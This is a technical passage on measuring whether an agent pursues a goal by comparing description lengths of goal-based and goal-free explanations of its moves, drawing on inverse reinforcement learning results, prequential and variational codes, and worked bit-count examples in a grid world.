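The researchers tested LFIRL on three mazes, a kitchen with four tasks for a robot arm, a T-shaped block that the agent must push into position, and a robotic hand holding a pen. The table gives training times in hours, including the diffusion policy's, and the correlation of each recovered reward with the true one.

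| Environment | IQ-Learn, hours | Fastest earlier method, hours | LFIRL, hours | AIRL, correlation | IQ-Learn, correlation | LFIRL, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 6.88 | 1.38 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Medium maze | 10.10 | 2.65 | 1.07 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Large maze | 10.88 | 3.05 | 1.80 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Kitchen | 13.72 | 3.33 | 1.87 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
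| T-shaped block | 8.55 | 1.57 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Pen | 14.88 | 3.79 | 1.71 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.79 |

LFIRL was 1.7 to 3.2 times as fast as the fastest earlier method in each environment. IQ-Learn was slow even though it has no adversarial loop. Chen and colleagues say this is because it still relies on policy or value quantities that change with the current reward.

They also tested the rewards for the mazes and the kitchen by training a new policy from each one. The hours in the table appear to exclude this training. With LFIRL's reward, the new policy solved the small maze in 98% of attempts, the medium one in 39% and the large one in 31%. The large maze has the highest correlation in the table but the lowest success rate, so a reward can closely resemble the true one and still fail to produce the behaviour. The new policy's training may also explain the low success rate, since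 finding a distant goal by trial and error is harder in a large maze.

An observer using LFIRL must also choose a reference policy, which is what the agent would do if all actions were equally valuable. LFIRL explains behaviour relative to this policy, so the choice affects which goal is attributed. Replacing a uniform reference with a different one lowered the return on a simulated swimming robot from 285 to 208 and raised it on a hopping robot from 3,414 to 3,868. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that demonstrations alone cannot separate an unknown reference policy from the reward. An observer who used the agent's own policy as the reference would find no reward at all. The observer therefore has to fix the reference in advance, as part of the stated planner.

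### Planning again from the recovered reward

The receiver of a two-part code has the planner but not the policy that the observer trained alongside the reward. A code length computed with that policy therefore measures how well the observer imitated the agent and gives little information about the goal.

Suppose a goal-free model of the 50 moves in the earlier worked example takes 20 bits to describe and encodes the moves in another 35, for a total of 55. An observer then uses the derivation to turn this model into a reward. The reward contains the model, so describing it takes at least 20 bits, and the goal-based description also totals at least 55. It would look 20 bits shorter than the goal-free one if the observer reported only the 35 bits for the moves.

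To measure compression, the observer has to score the recovered reward like any other candidate, by counting the bits needed to describe it and planning for it from scratch, without using the trained policy or the recorded states.

Running the planner again on the learned reward identifies a reward that carries no information, such as GAIL's final discriminator, under which the 50 moves take the full 100 bits. It also identifies a reward that lags behind the policy because training stopped early. It does not identify a reward that copies the policy, because a planner given r = ln π in the same environment returns π exactly. Seeing that such a reward gains nothing requires counting the bits needed to describe it. This agrees with Kosoy's reply that evaluating such a reward means running the policy.

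A reward stored in a neural network takes many bits to describe. One layer connecting 256 units to 256 others has 65,536 weights. Even at one bit per weight, describing that layer takes as many bits as describing 32,768 moves by blind guessing. For most records, the observer would have to find a much simpler reward that resembles the network's, such as a short list of goal states. The simpler reward may have a different optimal plan, which is another reason to plan again.

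Planning afresh requires at least one full solve, but this is still far less computation than a search with 1,000 updates. In an environment as large as the grid with ten movable objects, the observer would have to replace that solve with reinforcement learning, as Chen and colleagues did for the mazes and the kitchen. A low score could then mean that the reward is wrong or that the new learner failed, as with the large maze. To help tell which, the observer could train the same learner on a known reward of similar difficulty in the same environment. If it fails there as well, the low score is only weak evidence that the recovered reward is wrong.

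### How far smaller reward classes help

Forbidding the reward to depend on actions, as MEG did in CliffWorld, removes most of the copies. In the 40-cell grid, a state-only reward has 40 numbers, too few to reproduce every policy with 120. In a deterministic environment, the formulas above then require

> ln π(a | s) − ln π(b | s) = γ × [ V(s_a) − V(s_b) ]

where s_a and s_b are the states that actions a and b lead to. The agent's preference between two moves must come from the values of the places they lead to.

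An agent that walks clockwise around a block of four cells violates this condition. From the top left cell, it can go to the top right or the bottom left, and it prefers the top right. From the bottom right cell, it has the same two options but prefers the bottom left. The two cells can't each have a higher value than the other, so no state-only reward fits the circling perfectly.

This repair depends on what counts as the state. If the state also records the last move, arriving at the top right cell from the left and arriving from below are different states, and their values can differ. This removes the contradiction, so a state-only reward function can reward the agent for circling. The same is true in partly hidden environments if the observer uses the whole history as the state, because the history includes every earlier action.

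State-only rewards also allow too much freedom in large environments. An agent with a continuous state may never visit the same state twice, so a flexible reward can fit a spurious goal to almost any single trajectory. Restricting rewards to states excludes some genuine goals too, such as saving fuel when fuel use depends on the action and isn't recorded in the state. The restriction makes it harder to copy the agent's behavior into the reward, but the observer still needs to count the reward's bits.

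Limiting the rewards to a small class makes a stronger test. Ho and Ermon discuss methods that allow only weighted sums of a few chosen features. They see a drawback in these methods, which often fail to reproduce the expert unless the features are very carefully designed. For a goal score, success is informative because the method could have failed. By the common rule of ½ log₂ T bits per fitted number, where T is the number of moves, eight weights fitted to 50 moves take about 23 bits. If eight weights predict thousands of moves well, they can't be doing so by storing the policy.

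The features can still encode a goal-free policy. If one feature is the log-probability that the goal-free model gives an action, a weight of 1 on that feature alone recreates the model's entire policy. The observer should therefore choose the features before seeing the behaviour, or count the bits needed to describe them.

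## How far can the approximations move the score?

In a large environment, the observer rarely finds either of the two shortest descriptions that the compression gain compares. Suppose the best goal-based description the observer finds is a bits longer than the shortest one, and the best goal-free description is f bits longer than the shortest one. The observer then reports

> reported gain = exact gain + f − a

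If a receiver could recover the moves from each description alone, a and f cannot be negative, so each reported length is an upper bound on its true minimum. The reported gain is the difference between these two lengths, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true gain. It is too high when f is larger than a and too low when a is larger than f.

The observer knows the sign of the error only when one side is exact. MacDermott and colleagues can describe the MEG that their search finds as a lower bound because their baseline, blind guessing, has a known code length. With an exact baseline, f is zero, so the search can only make the score too low.

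### The errors in bits

In the worked example with 40 cells and 50 moves, the goal-based description takes 30 bits and the goal-free one takes 55, so the exact gain is 25 bits. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time.

| What the observer does | Change in gain | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the search at a neighbouring cell, for which only 44 moves are best | −14.4 | 10.6 |
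| Writes the reward as a map with one bit per cell | −34.7 | −9.7 |
| Leaves out the bits that name the goal cell | +5.3 | 30.3 |
| Uses a goal-free model that needs 70 bits | +15.0 | 40.0 |
| Plans only ten steps ahead, when 15 of the moves start farther away | −30.0 | −5.0 |
| Uses a planner that has memorised the agent's three mistakes | +19.0 | 44.0 |

An incomplete search lowers the gain because it picks the wrong cell, which leaves six mistakes to describe instead of three. The map lowers the gain because it takes 40 bits, while a single goal cell takes only 5.3. Leaving out the reward's bits raises the gain, but the receiver can no longer decode the description. A weak goal-free model also raises the gain.

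The choice of planner can lower or raise the gain. A planner with a short horizon rates all four directions equally when the goal is far away, so each of those 15 moves takes 2 bits to encode. A planner that has memorised the mistakes saves the 19 bits otherwise needed to describe them.

Approximating the map is enough to reverse the verdict. Even if the observer has found the right goal and planned for it exactly, the odds go from 33 million to 1 in favour of a goal to about 830 to 1 against. Errors can also cancel. An observer who stops at the neighbouring cell and uses the 70-bit goal-free model reports a gain of 25.6 bits, which is almost correct because both descriptions are too long by about 15 bits.

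An observer who goes through the rewards from shortest to longest can at least put limits on the gain. Suppose the observer has solved for every reward with a description of up to 20 bits, which takes at most 34 seconds in this grid, and the best total so far is 60 bits. Describing any other reward takes more than 20 bits, and describing the moves adds at least 5.7. The shortest goal-based description is therefore between 25.7 and 60 bits. If the goal-free minimum is exactly 55 bits, the gain is between −5 and 29.3 bits, so it could be positive or negative. With a neural goal-free model, the gain has no lower limit, because the observer might still find a better network.

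### Describing a neural reward

The wasteful map adds about 35 bits, but a neural network can add far more. MacDermott and colleagues used a reward network with one hidden layer of 256 units. Such a network with 40 inputs, one for each square, and one output would have 10,753 parameters, which take 344,096 bits at 32 bits each.

With four actions, a perfect prediction saves only 2 bits per move compared with random guessing. The agent would have to make 172,048 perfectly predicted moves before the saving equaled the bits needed to encode the weights. At the 34.3 nats per episode that the search achieved in CliffWorld, this would take about 7,000 episodes, whereas offsetting the bits for a reward with four levels per square would take two.

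Most of those bits describe the network and not the reward. The network assigns one number to each of 40 squares, so the observer could list its outputs in 1,280 bits and get the same plan. Such a list is impossible in the grid with ten movable objects, so there the observer needs a shorter way to describe the network itself.

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, compared several ways of doing this for image classifiers. In their setting, a sender and a receiver both have the images, and the sender transmits the labels. To score behaviour, an observer would replace the images with observations and the labels with actions. The table gives the total length in thousands of bits for two standard image sets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs).

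| Code in Blier and Ollivier | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Blind guessing | 199 | 166 |
| All weights at 32 bits | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Compressed network | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Variational code | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Prequential code | 4.1 | 45.3 |

A variational code describes each weight only as precisely as necessary. The sender and receiver agree on a prior distribution α over the weights, and training produces a narrower distribution β. The total is

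> KL(β ‖ α) + average code length of the labels when the weights come from β

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, counts the bits needed to narrow α down to β. A weight whose value doesn't matter can keep its prior distribution and add nothing. If α and β are normal distributions with the same centre and β is half as wide, the weight adds 0.46 bits instead of 32. At that rate the 10,753 parameters take about 4,900 bits, still far more than a table of 40 reward levels needs.

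A prequential code never sends the weights at all:

1. The sender encodes the first few labels by blind guessing.
2. The sender and receiver each train the same network on the labels sent so far, using the same random seed.
3. The sender encodes the next block of labels with that network's predictions.
4. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue.

The receiver ends up with both the labels and the trained network. On MNIST this took about a fifth as many bits as the variational code, which surprised Blier and Ollivier because variational training minimises its own code length. They suggest that the optimisation may be imperfect or the family of distributions too simple, but leave the question open. In a goal score, a variational estimate of a reward's length may therefore be several times too long, which would make the gain too low.

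The device formula of Orseau and colleagues also works as a prequential code, because it predicts each response from the earlier ones in the same context. It encodes six identical responses in 6.4 bits, whereas naming the response would take 2 bits, so a prequential code is not always shorter. It is longer here because it also allows for systems that respond at random.

### Learning the reward as the record goes on

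The same procedure can use a goal to encode an agent's moves. After each block of moves, the observer infers a reward from the moves so far, computes a plan for that reward and uses the plan to predict the next block. The receiver can repeat the inference, so the description needs no separate term for the reward. If the observer updates the reward after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 moves, a record of 50 moves takes six reward searches. At 1,000 planning solves per search, the total is 6,000.

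This also handles rewards that merely copy the behaviour. A reward that copies the first 16 moves predicts the next 16 no better than a goal-free model trained on the same moves, so it gives no gain. The predictions must still come from planning again for the inferred reward.

Prequential codes compress short records badly. One of Blier and Ollivier's larger networks predicted CIFAR-10 labels better than blind guessing after 1,000 images, but it needed 5,000 to make up for its poor start. A network can't catch up in a record of 50 moves. Its slow start makes the gain too low if the network represents the reward, and too high if the network is the goal-free model. Blier and Ollivier reduce the problem by switching between models during the encoding. In goal scoring, the observer could start with a small table of reactions and switch to a network once the network predicts better.

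Researchers have also tried to separate the bits that describe the model from those that describe the data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) estimates the model's share as the area under the learning curve above its final level, which is the extra code length the learner accumulates before it finishes learning. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses a similar estimate but warns that it is not rigorous, because the code covers the data and the model together.

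Yang and colleagues prove part of what was missing. They define the regret as the prequential length minus the code length of the labels under the final network, and prove that on average it is at least as large as the description length of the trained weights. This description length is measured against the distribution of weights that the training procedure tends to produce. The theorem requires the final network to fit its training labels well without memorising them, and nobody can check the exact condition directly.

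Yang and colleagues therefore tested a prediction of the theorem. Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the regret correlated at 0.92 with the gap between training and test loss, compared with 0.25 for an earlier estimate of the information in the weights. In a second test with 99 networks, three that had barely learned their task had a negative regret, which cannot bound any description length.

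An observer who wants only the compression gain can avoid this difficulty, because the gain depends on the two totals, not on how each is split between model and data. The split matters to someone who wants to know how complex the agent's goal is.

Most of a pretrained network's weights exist before the observer sees any behaviour. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) recommends prequential codes for fine-tuning, where the number of parameters is a poor measure of how much a network has learned. If both descriptions may use the same pretrained network, its original weights add no bits to either. The observer has to make sure that the network's training data did not include the agent's moves.

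Two-part codes have improved as well. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives a network a shorter description if many nearby weight settings make nearly the same predictions. If a fraction 2⁻²⁰⁰ of all settings would do equally well, the description takes about 200 bits, however many weights the network has. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that asymptotically optimal two-part and variational codes exist for Transformers, the type of network behind current language models. An observer still has to find weights with a short description under such a code.

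### A planner that already contains the behaviour

The number of bits used to describe the reward is not meaningful if the planner has memorized the agent's moves, because the sender and receiver both have the planner from the start, and the description length therefore excludes everything stored in its weights.

In the extreme case, the planner ignores the reward and returns the recorded moves. Encoding the moves then takes 5.7 bits under any of the 40 goals, and each total is 11 bits. The reported gain is 44 bits whichever cell the observer names as the goal.

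Armstrong and Mindermann found this degenerate planner, which they call indifferent, among the simplest explanations of any policy. They show that any planner and reward that together produce a policy also provide a way to compute it, so the shortest such pair cannot be much shorter than the policy's own description. A few fixed instructions also turn any policy into an indifferent planner with a reward of zero, or into a greedy planner (one that looks only at the next reward) with the contrived reward. These empty explanations are therefore within a constant number of bits of the shortest possible one.

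Other simplicity rules fail too. Counting running time does not help, because an indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy. Limiting the planner's complexity still allows the greedy pair, and limiting the reward's complexity still allows the indifferent one. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude both pairs, but a planner that is indifferent in some states and greedy in the rest could pass.

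Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that, at least for human behaviour, the explanation people would accept is longer than the empty ones, because it would have to specify every bias and its strength. For example, it would have to include how far an irrelevant number shifts the price someone will pay for chocolate and why the effect is weaker for wine. Even if the accepted explanation were just as short as the empty ones, description length alone would not favour it.

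An observer can still choose among a few planners if the description includes the choice. Picking one of 16 planners adds 4 bits, and a better-fitting planner can easily save more than that over 50 moves. A planner with a million weights fitted to the same 50 moves would add far more than the 100 bits the moves contain.

The observer can test whether a planner has stored the behaviour by running the whole procedure, including any training of the planner, on random moves. Blier and Ollivier prove that random labels are almost impossible to compress, whatever code the sender chooses beforehand or afterwards. For 50 random moves, the chance that any code saves more than 11 bits is below one in 1,000. If the procedure reports a saving of 89 bits, as it would with the indifferent planner, the description has left something out. Another quick test is to replace the inferred reward with an unrelated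 one. If the planner predicts the moves equally well under both, it is not using the reward.

### Wrong assumptions about how the agent plans

A planner can describe the agent wrongly even if it has stored nothing. Suppose an agent has a reward of 1 three steps away and a reward of 2 ten steps away in the opposite direction. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent goes to the nearer reward, but a planner that uses 0.92 predicts the farther one. After the agent's first step, the distances are two and eleven, and the planner's prediction matches the agent's choice.

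Over ten such trips, the planner mispredicts 10 of the 30 moves. If the agent can move in four directions, encoding the moves takes about 46 bits, compared with 5 bits under the correct discount factor, so an error of 0.02 in the discount factor adds about 41 bits to the description.

The observer may never notice this error if the reward is also unknown. Lowering the farther reward from 2 to 1.7 makes the planner with the wrong discount factor predict every move correctly, so the score is high even though the inferred reward is wrong. The mistake could matter if someone rearranges the environment. With the true discount factor, a farther reward of 2 and one of 1.7 lead to different choices when the distances differ by six steps instead of seven.

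In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate derive conditions for how far behaviour may depart from the assumed planner before the error in the inferred reward exceeds a chosen threshold. They conclude that even very mild departures can lead to very large errors. Because their result concerns the reward rather than the code length, it gives reason to doubt which goal a high score identifies, even when the score is accurate.

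Attributing the wrong beliefs to an agent can reverse the goal inferred from its behavior. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a poker hand that only one unlikely hand could beat, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls. She may want to win the money and think, based on the odds, that her hand is better. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to charm him, and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is better. Her call fits both of these opposite goals. More data about how she plays against others might help, but only with further assumptions about what she believes and how well she reasons.

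Instead of assuming a planner, one can try to learn it from data, as Rohin Shah and colleagues did in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). Armstrong and Mindermann, who discuss an early version of this work, explain that the planner starts out as noisily rational and then adapts to a systematically irrational agent. Shah and colleagues report that a learned planner could recover rewards better than a wrong assumption did, but the loss from replacing an exact planner with a trainable approximation sometimes outweighed the gain from learning.

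For a goal score, the observer should train such a planner on other agents whose rewards are known, then leave it unchanged. The planner can then reflect common biases without storing the moves it has to explain. This works only if the observed agent has similar biases, which is hard to know for an unfamiliar kind of agent.

### Checks on an approximate score

The most direct check is to shrink the environment until the exact calculation is possible. With three movable objects instead of ten, the 40-cell grid has 2.56 million states, and 100 sweeps take about two seconds per reward. There are 160 goals that place the agent or one of the objects in a particular cell, and the observer can solve all of them exactly in under six minutes. Running the approximate method on the same agents then shows how much longer its goal-based descriptions are than the exact ones. The observer should compare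 the goal-free descriptions separately, because large errors in the two kinds of description may cancel in the gain.

A good result in the small version may not carry over to the large one. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' tests, for example, value iteration did best in the smallest domain but failed in larger ones. Repeating the comparison with one, two and three objects shows whether the errors grow with the size of the environment. If they double with each added object, an estimate for ten objects is of little use.

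In the full environment, the observer can track how both code lengths change as computation increases. Suppose the number of planning solves goes from 1,000 to 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000, and the goal-based total falls from 70 bits to 58, 52 and 51. With the same increases in computation, the goal-free total falls from 60 bits to 57, 56 and 56. The gain rises from −10 bits to −1, 4 and 5, so an observer who stopped at 2,000 solves would have reached the opposite conclusion. When the totals stop falling, they may be close to their true minimums, but they also stop falling when the search is stuck at a poor reward.

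To test whether a reward has stored the behaviour, the observer uses some of the agent's trips to choose the reward and train the goal-free model, fixes both, and then encodes the held-out trips. The reward cannot have stored moves that the observer did not use to choose it, so the score need not count the length of a neural reward's description, which could otherwise hide a useful prediction. A reward that copies the agent's policy may still predict the new trips well, but a goal-free model trained on the same trips should predict them equally well, so the gain would be close to zero.

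A changed environment is a harder test. If someone moves a wall, a planner with the right goal can find the new route, while a copy of the old policy may walk into the wall. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such changes may help to separate true goals from spurious ones. They also warn that MEG can depend heavily on the agent's usual surroundings. Two almost identical policies may receive very different scores if a different first move leads them to spend their time in different places.

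One overconfident prediction can dominate a held-out score. With four possible moves, mixing 1% of uniform random guessing into every prediction limits any move's contribution to 8.6 bits and adds at most 0.015 bits per move. The observer should do this for both descriptions and choose the percentage beforehand.

The searches for rewards and for goal-free models should use the same amount of computation. In the 40-cell grid, solving for one reward takes as much computation as testing 640 tables of reactions on a record of 50 moves. An observer who tries 1,000 rewards should therefore test 640,000 tables, or use the same computation to train a goal-free network. Even then, the two searches may have different errors, since good goal-free models may be harder to find than good rewards. The observer can check how much this affects the score by doubling only the goal-free search. If the reported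 gain is 5 bits and the extra search removes 4 of them, the observer should keep searching before attributing a goal.
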